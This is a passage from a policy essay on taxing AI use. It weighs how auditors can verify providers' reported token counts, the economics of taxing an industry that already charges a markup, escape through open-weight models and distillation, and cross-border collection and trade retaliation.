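The last resort is a full inspection, in which the developer must show an auditor how the model produced its tokens. Developers will resist because this exposes trade secrets, but Irwin and colleagues accept that a token tax would require full inspections for now, because researchers have not yet solved the problems with outside checks and standard rates.

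### How well can auditors check a token count?

Almost all the research on checking token counts is about providers that overcharge customers. A tax gives providers a reason to report too few tokens to the government, so methods that detect overcharging may not detect underreporting.

*Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) describes a way to check the token counts that providers report for visible answers. The auditor sends questions to a provider and uses the model's own probabilities to estimate how many tokens each answer would normally take. A running score starts at 1 and rises when the provider reports more tokens than expected. The auditor accuses the provider if the score passes 20, which keeps the risk of accusing an honest provider below 5%. For example, if each answer has one extra token and the test gives each extra token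 a weight of 0.07, the score grows by about 7% per answer and passes 20 after 45 answers. Random variation slows the test in practice, but it caught dishonest providers within about 70 answers.

These experiments used simulated providers and small models. The auditor also needs the model's probabilities, so auditing a private model this way is closer to a full inspection than an outside check. A provider that reported too few tokens would lower the score and never trigger an accusation. Auditors could fix this by reversing the test so that missing tokens raise the score.

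Hidden reasoning tokens are harder to measure. *CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the provider turns each hidden token into a numerical fingerprint and commits to the full list with a short code. An auditor then checks a sample to see whether the tokens are real and relevant to the answer. The system caught 94.7% of cases when there were three fake tokens for every genuine one, but only 40.1% when there was one fake for every ten. One of its two relevance checks also wrongly rejected about 12% of honest samples. A tax would encourage providers to leave tokens off the list, and the system would probably miss this because the remaining tokens would still be real and relevant.

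Wang and colleagues instead estimate the hidden token count from the question and the answer. One version of their estimator came within a third of the true number for 88% of general questions, but for only 58% to 64% of questions in mathematics, coding and medicine. Its errors partly cancelled out, so its totals were off by about 5% to 17%. Totals matter most for a tax, but an error of that size could still hide a lot of undeclared use. The provider supplies the data that trains the estimator, and *Token Inflation* (2026) shows that a dishonest provider can exploit this to distort the estimates. It concludes that reliable counts must be tied to trustworthy evidence of the computation itself.

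Producing such evidence for every request would take a lot of computation, so *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit that checks a random sample. The auditor poses as an ordinary customer, then requires the provider to prove cryptographically how it produced the answers. Suppose a provider cheats on 10% of requests, and a check on one of those requests has only a 1% chance of detecting it. The auditor needs about 3,000 requests for a 95% chance of catching the provider, whether it serves a million requests a day or a billion. If the provider cheats on only 1% of requests, the auditor needs about 30,000.

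A tax office could buy tokens anonymously and check that its purchases appear in the records behind the provider's tax return. If the provider left out a random tenth of its sales, 29 purchases would give a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. A careful cheat would instead leave out sales to a few large, friendly customers, which this test wouldn't detect.

Signed receipts could make omissions easier to find. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for AI agents that buy model access through a broker. The broker and the provider both sign a record of each request the broker passes on, and an auditor matches every signed record to exactly one charge. In tests, the auditor rejected all 1,600 attempted attacks, and the system added about 60 milliseconds to each request. But the auditor can match only the records that somebody submits, so it would miss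 a sale that the broker and the provider agree to hide if the customer doesn't keep a record.

### When the cloud company is also the developer

Checking a developer's logs against its cloud company's logs works only if the cloud company has no reason to help the developer cheat. Google makes the Gemini models and runs them in its own data centres, so both sets of logs belong to the company that owes the tax. Irwin and colleagues would apply the same rules to a combined company, but that doesn't provide an independent check. Even a separate cloud company may not be neutral if it earns a fee from reselling the developer's model.

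Officials would have to look outside the company, to customers' copies of their bills, utility meters, chip suppliers' sales records and anonymous purchases that officials make themselves. This evidence would probably reveal a large understatement of sales. It would reveal much less about internal research, because no customer is billed for it and chips draw power whether they are doing research or serving customers. To measure internal research, officials would need sensors they control or a full inspection of the company's job records.

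### Taxing value or taxing quantity

Most of these difficulties disappear if the tax is a percentage of the bill. Irwin and colleagues define their tax this way, so officials could collect most of it without counting tokens. If a business pays $1,000 for model access and the tax is 10%, the tax is $100 however many tokens the invoice lists. The buyer usually wants the full $1,000 on record to deduct it from its profits, while the seller would prefer to report less, and officials can compare the two sets of books.

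A fixed charge per token gives the buyer no such reason to care. Suppose the $1,000 buys 100 million tokens and the charge is 50 cents per million, so the tax is $50. If the seller switches to a tokeniser that splits text into longer pieces, it can sell the same text as 50 million tokens at twice the price per token. The customer still pays $1,000 before tax, but the tax falls to $25, and both sides may benefit.

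A tax on value needs a genuine price, which is missing when a company sells to its own subsidiary or gives AI away. In those cases, the House token tax bill would use the tokens' market value, but officials would need both a price and a token count to calculate it, so they would face the problems of auditing again.

Research compute often has no price. If a developer rents chips, a percentage tax on its cloud bill is as easy to collect as any other sales tax. A developer that owns its chips has no bill, only costs, which is why Wyden's staff would calculate a minimum value from those costs. A tax per operation would treat renters and owners alike, but it requires logs that the developer controls. Chip-hours, with a higher rate for faster chips, are probably the most practical quantity to tax. Cloud companies already bill by chip type and time, and inspectors can check an owner's reported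 chip-hours against the number of chips in its buildings.

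## What changes when models can be copied and delivered online?

A seller can add a tax on tokens to each bill, as a petrol station does with fuel duty. But the tokens' value comes from a file of model weights, which economists call non-rival because copying it leaves no less for anyone else. Because models are non-rival, a tax on their use can do harm where a tax on fuel would do good. Some users can also avoid the tax by running a copy themselves.

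### What a copy costs and what a request costs

If a hundred hospitals want the same model, the developer can train it once and copy the weights to a hundred data centres for little more than the cost of transferring the files. This makes the weights non-rival, but inference is rival because each request uses chips and electricity that nobody else can use at that moment. A server that can generate 10 million tokens an hour cannot serve hospitals that together need 11 million in that hour.

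Inference is also scarce at present. Anthropic told investors that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment," with more demand than it can serve, according to Tom's Hardware. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than the world's capacity to produce them.

Training a model has a large fixed cost, which is the same whether the model answers one request or a trillion. A developer recovers it by charging more than the marginal cost, which is the cost of serving one more request. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic kept about 85 cents of every dollar of revenue after paying to serve its customers, and 66 cents after also paying for partner fees and marketing. If it had charged only the marginal cost, it would have had nothing left for research.

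### When the price is already above the cost

The usual argument for a corrective tax assumes that sellers compete until the price falls to marginal cost. In 1969 the economist James Buchanan argued that governments should charge for the full harm only in "situations of competition", because a concentrated industry already sells too little, as Microeconomic Insights' *Can market based regulation reduce greenhouse gas emissions?* explains.

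Suppose a developer charges $15 per million tokens, serving them costs $5, and their use does $4 of harm to other people. The tokens cost society $9 in all. A customer who values them at $13 won't buy, though the sale would leave society $4 better off. Every customer who does buy pays $10 above the cost of service, which is more than enough to cover the harm, but the developer keeps that money instead of compensating the people harmed.

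Now suppose a $4 tax raises the price to $19. If 40 customers value a million tokens at amounts spread evenly between $15 and $19, all of them stop buying. They valued the tokens at $17 on average. The tax prevents $160 of harm but gives up $480 of gains to customers and the developer, so society loses $320, or $8 for each customer who stops buying.

If the price rises by the full amount of the tax, the best rate is:

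best tax = harm − (price − marginal cost)

In this example, any tax on use lowers welfare unless the harm is more than $10. A harm of $13 would justify a tax of $3. For a harm of $4, the formula gives −$6, which is a subsidy.

The invented figures are close to Anthropic's in 2026, if partner fees and marketing count as costs of a sale. But its margin has changed quickly. In 2024 the company spent $1.94 on servers for each dollar customers paid, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap*. The table applies Anthropic's average cost of service in three periods to the same $15 price and $4 of harm.

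| Period | Serving cost | Price minus cost | Best tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $29.10 | −$14.10 | $18.10 |
| First half of 2025 | $13.20 | $1.80 | $2.20 |
| First half of 2026 | $2.25 | $12.75 | −$8.75 |

In 2024 investors were paying about half the cost of every request, so customers probably used too much even without counting the harm, and a tax would have been easy to justify. Two years later the same tax would have done damage. It could become justified again, because Anthropic warns that its margins may shrink as new hardware arrives before the revenue to pay for it.

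Average costs can mislead when every chip is busy, because one more request displaces another customer's, and its real cost is whatever that customer would have gained. If that is close to $15, the markup is rationing scarce chips, not holding use below the best level. A small tax would then shorten the queue without reducing the number of tokens served, so it would do little good or harm until developers added capacity. The markup also doesn't restrain customers on fixed monthly subscriptions, since their next request costs them nothing, at least until they reach the plan's limit.

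Economists have disagreed about how much Buchanan's objection matters in practice. Oates and Strassmann argued in 1984 that the gains from a corrective tax would probably be much larger than the losses from market power. Goel and Hsieh (1997) found in *Market structure, pigouvian taxation, and welfare* that a tax on a monopolist can still help if the monopoly distorts the market only a little. The American cement industry is both polluting and concentrated, so it offers a test of the disagreement. A study of the industry, summarised by Microeconomic Insights, found that if a tonne of carbon does $45 of damage, the best carbon tax for inland markets is $15.

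The objection is probably stronger for a token tax than for a carbon tax. A factory can respond to a carbon tax by emitting less for each tonne of product, but a token tax gives developers no reason to make each token less harmful. It works only by reducing use, which greatly harms society when the markup is large. Irwin and colleagues respond to the related complaint that a tax would stop cheap AI from spreading by arguing that the risks to jobs and equality outweigh the benefit of lower prices. That may be true when a firm replaces its whole support staff, but it is less plausible when a nurse uses AI to summarise notes, and the tax rate is the same for both.

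### A markup is not the same as a tax

If the markup already restrains use, a government might rely on it instead of a tax. *Monopoly Power, Political Power, and the Market for Bads* (Hemel 2017) explores this idea for beer. In its example, a beer costs 2 to make, and people buy 10 minus the price. Competing brewers would sell 8 beers at a price of 2, while a single brewer would sell 4 at a price of 6, the same outcome as taxing the competing brewers 4 per beer. Where politics rules out the tax, Hemel tentatively suggests that competition authorities should sometimes let makers of harmful products merge.

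Two of the problems that Hemel raises apply to AI. First, a seller that can charge each customer a different price has no reason to turn anyone away, so its market power raises its profits without reducing use. Developers do something like this when they offer free access, subscriptions and metered use of the same model. Second, high profits encourage investment in new harmful products.

The second problem is more serious at the frontier. A $10 markup and a $10 tax reduce use of today's model equally, but the markup helps fund the next model and the tax doesn't. Anyone whose main worry is that developers are building more capable systems too quickly should prefer the tax, even where it leaves the current model underused. Whether that lost use is justified depends on how much the tax delays development.

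### From the finished model to the next one

Suppose a developer expects to spend $6 billion on research and training for a new model, then sell 800 trillion tokens at $15 per million. Serving them costs $5 per million, so the developer expects to earn $8 billion above the cost of service, leaving a profit of $2 billion.

Once the model is trained, the developer can't recover the $6 billion by withdrawing it. The developer will keep selling the model as long as it receives more than $5 per unit after tax, so even a tax of $9 wouldn't lead it to stop. But if, before training, the developer expects to absorb a tax of $3 per unit, or 20% of the price, it expects to earn only $5.6 billion above the cost of service. That is less than the $6 billion training cost, so it has no reason to train the model. The break-even tax is $2.50 per unit. A tax that barely affects a model already on the market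 could therefore stop the developer from training its successor.

This tempts a government to impose a surprise tax on finished models, which would raise a lot of money and leave the models on sale. But developers would expect another such tax and invest less in the next model. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, consider a one-off tax on existing capital impractical for much the same reason.

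A tax on use also reduces the payoff from each extra experiment, without changing the experiment's cost. Under a 10% tax, the developer in the example can absorb $1.50 per unit and earn 15% less above its costs. Or it can raise its price to $16.50, sell 9% fewer units if customers cut back in proportion, and earn 9% less. Either response discourages research about as much as a 10% to 18% rise in its cost would. That means a delay of roughly 38 to 65 days if developers' demand for compute has an elasticity of 1, or 11 to 19 days if the elasticity is 0.3. In theory, a token tax that covered every sale would therefore slow research about as much as a compute tax at the same rate, or somewhat more.

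In practice, the tax's effect would often be much weaker, because the academic proposals exempt business customers, who provide much of the return on training models. The Decoder reported that Anthropic expected more than 80% of its 2028 revenue to come from its API and related business products. If the 10% tax applies to only a fifth of sales, the developer in the example loses about 3% of its earnings above costs, and the delay shrinks to a week or two at most.

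Developers get some of the return on a model by using it themselves. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's central plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI. A developer that values a new model mainly as a research tool would train it even if a tax took most of the profit from selling it.

A tax on use also leaves less money for research, as Calero notes, but that matters little for now. Mowshowitz counts $131 billion on hand at Anthropic, out of $141 billion raised, so current sales don't limit what the company can spend this year. Much of its future compute spending is also already committed. Since late 2025 it has agreed to spend at least $417 billion renting chips and servers, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40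 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, which the company links to buying capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. A tax on use would mostly affect later contracts, so a government that wanted to slow training next year would have to tax training itself.

Models earn their money quickly, however. TechCentral.ie reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter. A two-year tax would therefore cover most of the earning life of every model released in its first eighteen months, but it would barely affect a model due out just before the tax expired.

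### Does a tax on use protect the largest developers?

A newcomer has to spend as much on training as an established rival but expects fewer customers. Suppose it would sell 640 million units in the example above. Without a tax, it would earn $6.4 billion above the cost of service, slightly more than the $6 billion it spends on research. If it absorbs a 10% tax, it earns only $5.44 billion, which doesn't cover the research, so it gives up. The established developer still earns $6.8 billion after the tax, so it carries on and picks up some of the customers the newcomer would have served.

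*Market-Based Emissions Regulation and Industry Dynamics* (Fowlie, Reguant and Ryan, 2013) found a similar effect in simulations of the cement industry. A carbon price of $21 a tonne did almost no net damage if firms kept their plants as they were. Once the model let firms shrink or close their plants, the net loss passed $1 billion, because fewer firms held the capacity and they had more power to raise prices. A study of a token tax that assumed developers never shrink or leave could miss this kind of loss.

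Established developers would probably get less protection in AI. Irwin and colleagues' plan would protect newcomers until their revenue reached a threshold. A trained model also loses value much faster than a cement plant, so established developers, like newcomers, have to pay for the next model. TechCentral.ie observes that no paid model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google has stayed on top for long.

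Companies with other businesses may be best able to absorb a tax. Anthropic told investors that "substantially all" of its revenue comes from its AI tools, while Google and Meta can cover losses with advertising revenue. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic's prospectus lists AI-specific taxes as a risk. The prospectus has more than 90 pages of risks, so the listing is weak evidence of how the company expects a tax to affect it.

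### Copies that nobody sells

A firm that runs an open-weight model on its own chips owes no token tax, and the developer may not know the copy exists.

Customers' ability to switch to open models limits how high a tax on API use can go. Suppose a firm pays $15 per million tokens for a closed model, which customers can reach only through its owner's service. Running an open model itself would cost the firm $6, including chips, power and staff, but the closed model's better answers are worth an extra $12 to it. The firm will pay up to $18 for the closed model, so a tax above $3, or 20%, would make it switch. If open models improve until the closed model's advantage is worth only $10, the highest tax the firm will accept falls to $1, or about 7%.

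Customers can also buy open models from companies that host them, and a token tax would cover those sales. The tax can't go as high there before customers start running the model themselves, because they would get the same product. If a host charges $5.50 for a model that a firm could run for $6, a 10% tax raises the host's price to $6.05, making self-hosting slightly cheaper. A firm with little work to run would stay with the host, since its own chips would sit idle most of the day.

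The height of the ceiling depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, on an index that combines many tests. The gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For hacking and other cyber skills, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated the lag at six to seven months in October, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the strongest open model. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated four to seven months, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported in August.

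Public tests may overstate how well open models perform. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong analyzing 17 tests, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on. The longer lag may be the better guide for many firms' work, so the ceiling on the tax may be higher.

TechCentral.ie reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, costs half as much as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. A percentage tax widens that gap in dollars. If a task costs $10 on Opus and $5 on Kimi, a 20% tax on both raises the difference from $5 to $6. A firm that runs Kimi itself avoids the tax altogether.

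Customers are already dividing their work between open and closed models. At Vercel, a platform that passes software developers' requests to many models, open models handled more than half of the text in August, up from 13% in April, but Anthropic still received nearly two thirds of the spending. Cheap bulk work seems to move easily, while customers pay heavily to keep their hardest tasks on closed models. Bulk work would therefore probably be the first to escape a token tax, which matters for harms that grow with volume, such as spam and perhaps the loss of routine jobs.

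The cement study illustrates how much untaxed substitutes can lower the best tax rate. On the coasts, where American producers compete with imports that don't pay the carbon price, the best tax was only $5 a tonne, a third of the inland rate.

Moving users to their own copies can also make misuse worse, because anyone who holds the weights can remove a model's safeguards, as Semafor notes. Suppose a million tokens bought through a monitored API do $4 of harm on average, and a million from a copy without safeguards do $12. Each million tokens that a tax drives out of the API then avoids $4 of harm, but total harm rises if more than a third of that use moves to unmonitored copies. Nobody has measured that share, but it is likely to be high for criminals, who would avoid both the tax and the monitoring.

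### Copying through paid use

Someone without access to a model's weights can still copy part of what it can do. Hindustan Times' *A Backlash Against Anthropic Is Brewing in Silicon Valley* describes distillation as querying a model, potentially millions of times, and training another model on its answers. Anthropic and OpenAI have accused some Chinese developers of doing this to their models. The copy is inexact, and the imitator still needs its own model and the compute to train it.

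A token tax covers distillation because the imitator pays for its requests, but the amount is small. If each of the 13 million exchanges that Anthropic accused MiniMax of extracting from Claude had cost 16 cents, the total would have been about $2.1 million, and a 10% tax would have added $210,000. That is negligible for an imitator that saves even a small part of a frontier developer's research bill, and under an exemption for business customers it would owe no tax.

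A government could deter distillation through price only by charging customers for what they do with the answers, which API bills don't show. Developers are better placed to act because they can look for and cut off accounts that send huge numbers of systematic questions.

Whether governments should deter distillation depends on their aim. Distillation gives users cheaper models sooner and shortens the time in which the original developer can charge well above cost. Like a tax on use, it therefore weakens the incentive to train the next frontier model, but it also spreads existing capabilities further. A government worried about the race at the frontier might tolerate that, but one worried that models could help more people make biological weapons would not.

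### Taxing what no meter records

People can share copies of a model's weights but not the same chip time, so a tax on hardware is the most direct way to reach those who run their own models. A firm that spends $4 on chip time to produce a million tokens would have to pay a 38% tax on that time to match a $1.50 tax on the same number of tokens from an API. But every other user of those chips would pay it too, including scientists running specialised models. Cloud companies that already collect a token tax would pay twice unless the government let them deduct one tax from the other, and the deduction would bring back the problem of checking what each chip had done. Small models would escape the hardware tax anyway because they run on ordinary computers, such as the college student's machine in Mowshowitz's example.

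Korinek and Lockwood oppose compute taxes for now because such taxes discourage investment. They think taxing the producers of compute is a better way to raise revenue. If chip companies earn monopoly profits far above what they needed to justify their investment, the government can tax those profits without reducing the supply of chips. But such a tax would not restrain AI, because the price and number of chips would stay the same.

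A government could instead charge the developer once, when it publishes the weights. Publication is easy to observe, and it is the last point at which one identifiable company controls every copy. The charge would have to cover all the harm that later users might do. If officials expected people to generate 2 quadrillion tokens with the model, at 50 cents of harm per million tokens, the charge would be $1 billion. Nobody can forecast such use within a factor of ten, and a developer that gives its model away has no sales revenue from it to cover the charge. The charge would also suppress useful models along with dangerous ones. Amodei has repeatedly warned about the risks of open weights, but he wrote that models without dangerous capabilities "are a public good", according to Hindustan Times. For a model that does have them, prohibiting release makes more sense than charging a fee, because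 a rich enough developer could pay the fee.

The remaining option is to tax the developer for building the model, whether or not it sells access. A tax on R&D compute applies before anyone can copy the model, so it suits harms that come from what a model can do. It is poorly suited to harms from use, because the tax is the same whether ten people download the model or ten million run it every day. It also works only if the government can tax the developer, and many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese developers.

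A tax on developers' profits would discourage research unless the government could tell an unusually high profit from a reward for risk, as Korinek and Lockwood explain. Suppose three developers each spend $6 billion, two fail completely and the third earns $18 billion above the cost of service. The third developer's $12 billion profit looks very high, but the three together have only broken even. A 50% tax on that profit would take $6 billion and leave them with a combined loss, so developers facing the same odds would expect to lose money. If the government also refunded $3 billion to each of the two that failed, the three would break even again and the tax would deter nobody, but it would raise nothing. Legislators would also find it hard to defend paying billions of dollars to failed AI companies.

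A tax on release or training would do nothing about weights people have already downloaded. Only a charge on the hardware could still affect how much they use those copies.

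## Can one country tax AI alone?

A country can tax the AI services that its residents buy even if the developer, the chips and the engineers are all abroad. Research compute is much harder for one country to tax, because a developer can rent chips in another country.

### Who collects from a cross-border sale

Economists distinguish taxes at origin, where a company makes a product, from taxes at destination, where a customer uses it. AI services can have two origins, because a developer can train a model in one country and run it for customers in another.

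Suppose an American developer does its research in the United States, hosts its model in Iceland and sells $1,000 of API access to a customer in Chile. The research compute behind that sale cost $400. The table shows what happens if only one of the three countries imposes a 10% tax.

| Tax | Who collects | Tax on this sale | If the servers move to Canada | If the research moves to Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
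| On research compute | United States | $40 | $40 | $0 |
| On sales from local servers | Iceland | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| On sales to local customers | Chile | $100 | $100 | $100 |

Iceland's tax is the easiest to escape. Serving the customer costs perhaps $150, so a $100 tax makes Iceland two thirds more expensive as a place to run the model. The developer can copy the weights to Canada and run the model there without the customer noticing. Irwin and colleagues expect companies to do this, so they would tie the tax to the country where the customer is billed.

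The tax on Chilean customers doesn't favour developers in any location. A Chilean developer selling to the same customer would pay it just as a foreign one would, and would owe nothing on its exports.

### How value-added taxes reach foreign sellers

Most countries with a value-added tax (VAT) on digital services already tax them at destination, meaning where the customer is. A foreign company that sells to households registers online with the local tax office, adds VAT at the local rate to its bills and sends in the tax. In the EU, one registration covers all member countries. Sellers work out where customers live from evidence such as their billing address, the country of their bank and their IP address.

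Business customers usually assess the VAT themselves. If a German manufacturer buys $1,000 of model access from the United States and the rate is 19%, it declares $190 of VAT and deducts the same $190 on the same return. It pays nothing extra, but the purchase is now in its records. Hospitals and banks bear some of the cost because most of what they sell is exempt from VAT, so they can't deduct all of the tax.

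The EU's single registration system for digital services collected more than €3 billion in tax in 2015, its first year, on about €18 billion of sales. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much tax sellers failed to pay. Much of the money also came from sellers in other EU countries, whose tax offices help each other. A tax office has less power over a small company on another continent.

AI should be easier to tax than most digital services because a few large companies make most of the sales. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which already deal with tax offices around the world. Sean Bray of the Tax Foundation told Bloomberg Government that countries should extend VAT to the digital services it doesn't cover instead of creating a separate tax for AI.

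A token tax that businesses couldn't deduct would need more enforcement than ordinary VAT. A multinational bank could buy all its model access through its office in an untaxed country and share it with staff everywhere. This would save it the full token tax, whereas avoiding VAT this way gains it little if it can deduct most of the VAT. Officials would therefore have to divide the token tax bill according to where the staff work.

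### Revenue without much restraint

Suppose Chile accounts for 2% of a developer's $25 billion in annual sales. A 10% tax on those sales would raise $50 million a year if they didn't fall, which is useful revenue for a country with no frontier developer.

A tax in Chile alone would barely affect the developer's research. In the earlier example, absorbing a 10% tax on all its sales reduced the developer's earnings above the cost of service by 15%. If only Chile charges the tax, those earnings fall by 0.3%, which would delay the developer's compute purchases by about a day if their elasticity is 1. If countries with 40% of the developer's sales charged the tax, it would reduce those earnings by 6% and delay the purchases by about 25 days, or about a week if the elasticity is 0.3.

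A tax at destination can still change what happens inside the country. If Chile wants to slow the replacement of its own call-centre workers, it needs to influence the price that Chilean employers pay for AI, which it controls. The same tax can't protect Chile from a dangerous model that someone trains and misuses abroad.

### Digital services taxes and American retaliation

Several countries have taxed large foreign technology companies on local revenue without waiting for an international agreement. In 2019, France introduced a 3% digital services tax on revenue from online advertising and marketplaces. It applied only to companies with at least €750 million of such revenue worldwide and €25 million in France, so most of the companies that paid were American.

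The United States responded by announcing 25% tariffs on about $1.3 billion of French goods, including handbags and cosmetics, then suspended them while negotiations continued. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its 3% tax, and Canada dropped the tax two days later, just before the first payments were due. But the threats don't always work. Britain kept its 2% tax when it reached a trade deal with the United States in May 2025.

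Retaliation can easily cost more than the tax raises. If Chile collects $50 million from an AI tax and the United States puts a 10% tariff on $1 billion of Chilean exports, the tariff comes to $100 million. Chilean exporters wouldn't bear all of that, but they would quickly complain to the government.

The details of an AI tax could make retaliation more likely. Irwin and colleagues propose exempting small firms. In a country without a large AI company, a high revenue threshold would leave mostly American firms paying, which was also the American complaint about France's digital services tax. Ordinary VAT is easier to defend because domestic sellers pay it too, although the Trump administration has complained about VAT as well.

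Irwin and colleagues think a coalition of countries would be harder to intimidate than a single country. They point out that the EU passed its data protection law and its AI Act despite American opposition. But both are regulations, and EU tax laws generally require every member government to agree, so one government that feared tariffs could block a common EU token tax.

### Customs duties on digital deliveries

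Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) first promised in 1998 not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, and they renewed the promise regularly until it expired this year. PwC's *WTO electronic transmissions moratorium expires* lists software downloads and cloud services as covered, so the promise probably applied to API access too. Countries could still charge VAT, because it is an internal tax rather than a customs duty.

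The moratorium lapsed on 30 March 2026, after a ministerial conference in Cameroon. According to the US Trade Representative's *Press Release Regarding the WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026), 164 members had agreed to extend it to the end of 2030, but Brazil and Turkey blocked the extension. Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026) reports that rich countries wanted a permanent ban so that digital trade would be predictable, while developing countries worried about losing customs revenue.

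The WTO moratorium on customs duties on electronic transmissions was still lapsed in the autumn. *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* (McLoone, 2026) reported on 6 October that a two-day meeting had settled nothing. Many countries have meanwhile committed in other agreements not to impose the duties. Some WTO members have adopted a separate agreement that bans them permanently. Trade β Blog (2026) reports that this agreement had 67 members by July, but that the United States, Brazil, India and Pakistan have all questioned its status within the WTO. The United States also has bilateral deals against such duties, and the law firm Hogan Lovells expects the lapse to have little immediate effect. The moratorium lapsed once before, from 1999 to 2001.

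A country outside these agreements could now try to put a duty on foreign API sales. It would first have to decide what it was taxing, because governments disagree about whether "electronic transmissions" means only the sending or also the content (World Trade Institute, 2026). Tokens don't pass through customs posts, so officials would have to rely on sellers to register and report, as they do for VAT.

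A duty also exempts domestic developers, which makes no sense if the aim is to reduce harm, because a worker who loses a job to a domestic model is no better off than one who loses it to an American model.

### Moving compute abroad

A tax on chips, electricity or research compute gives developers a reason to compute elsewhere, and Faivre and Cen warn that companies may "shop" for the lowest-tax location. Irwin and colleagues cite research showing that high taxes drive away innovation. The main study they cite followed inventors, who have to relocate to avoid a tax, but a developer can use foreign data centres without moving any staff.

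American states offer better evidence, because they compete for data centres with tax breaks. Virginia's legislative auditors estimated in 2019 that without the state's sales tax exemption, 90% of the investment by the data-centre companies that used it would have gone elsewhere. A 2018 review by the economist Timothy Bartik put the equivalent share for business incentives in general at 2% to 25%, so data centres seem unusually mobile. But moving from Virginia to Ohio is easier than moving to another country, with its own laws, power grid and security risks.

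Power prices alone seem too small to determine where a frontier developer builds. If a chip rents for $2 an hour and draws one kilowatt, electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour makes up 4% of the rent. Moving to a country where power costs 5 cents would save 1.5% of the rent. A 10% compute tax would add 20 cents an hour, so avoiding it would save more than getting electricity for free.

The availability of power matters much more, because delay is so expensive. A 10% tax on a site with $1 billion a year of compute would come to $100 million a year. If the developer earns about $2 of revenue per dollar of compute, as Anthropic did in the second quarter of 2026, opening six months later elsewhere would cost it about $500 million after subtracting the cost of the compute it didn't buy, which equals five years of the tax. A developer would therefore pay a modest tax for a site that is ready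 now, but would go abroad if a foreign site were ready just as soon.

Existing data centres can't move, but that does little to protect a country's tax base while the industry is growing so fast. If chip purchases keep growing 2.5-fold a year, two years after the tax begins about 84% of all AI chips will be ones bought since it started. Most of those could go to untaxed sites.

A government can reduce this leakage by taxing its own companies on the research compute they use anywhere in the world. An American developer would then owe the same amount whether it rented chips in Texas or Norway. It could escape the tax only by moving its legal home, a much bigger step than signing a foreign cloud contract. But foreign developers would still pay nothing, and American officials would have to check records from data centres they have no right to enter.

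### A charge at the border

The EU's carbon border levy charges importers for the emissions from making goods such as steel abroad, minus any carbon price the producer has already paid. A country with a tax on research compute could similarly charge foreign developers for the compute behind the models they sell there.

One model serves the whole world, so several countries could tax the same research compute. A foreign developer that spends $6 billion on research compute would owe $600 million at a 10% rate. If ten countries each charged that amount, the developer would pay as much in tax as it spent on the compute. Each country should therefore charge only for its share of the developer's sales. A country with 20% of sales would collect $120 million.

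With this correction, the charge is fair but weak. Each extra $100 million experiment would add only $2 million to the developer's bill in that country, a 2% tax on research instead of 10%. If countries that together made up 60% of sales adopted the charge, the rate would be 6%. Officials would also have to rely on the developer's own account of how much compute its research used, unless they estimated a figure and let the developer prove that it used less.

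### Would a tax hand the lead to China?

The most common objection to taxing frontier developers in one country is that Chinese companies would overtake them. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, makes a similar argument about regulation in *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China* (2026). It argues that Western companies divert engineers and money to compliance while China's state-backed companies face no comparable burden at home.

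This is a reasonable objection to a tax on American research compute, which Chinese developers wouldn't pay, but it is much weaker against a tax charged where the customer is. A French tax on API sales would apply equally to American and Chinese models, and Chinese developers would gain mainly when customers ran open-weight models themselves. That exception could be large. In GZERO Media's *Why AI needs a global referee* (2026), the political scientist Ian Bremmer says start-ups already use Chinese models widely because they are cheap and increasingly competitive, and argues that this makes rules in one country ineffective.

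Events in June 2026 showed how close the substitutes are. The US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners access to its two most capable models, according to Lawfare, a website on law and national security. Anthropic couldn't tell its users' nationalities in real time, so it withdrew the models from everyone. The next day the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download. Z.ai must have built the model well before the order, so the order didn't cause the release. A tax is also much milder than a withdrawal, since customers who value the American model can keep using it.

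Whether a tax would eliminate the United States' lead depends on the rate. The best open models, many of them Chinese, have trailed the best closed ones by about four months this year. If that is a fair measure of the lead, a 5% compute tax would shorten it by 6 to 19 days. Eliminating the lead would take a tax of about 36% at an elasticity of 1, or 177% at 0.3. These estimates may overstate the risk, because Chinese developers learn partly from American models, so slower American progress would also slow them somewhat.

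This reply works only for low tax rates. A tax too small to threaten the lead is also too small to slow frontier development much, so the reply is a better argument for taxing AI to raise revenue than for taxing it to restrain development.

Some critics reject the idea of a race. Another article in Lawfare argues that AI competition has no finish line. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how governments give up safeguards because they fear losing technological leadership. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety and the US-China Arms Race* concludes that the United States would keep its lead under safety rules, but it studied compulsory testing before release, which might burden developers quite differently from a tax.

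### Chips and agreements

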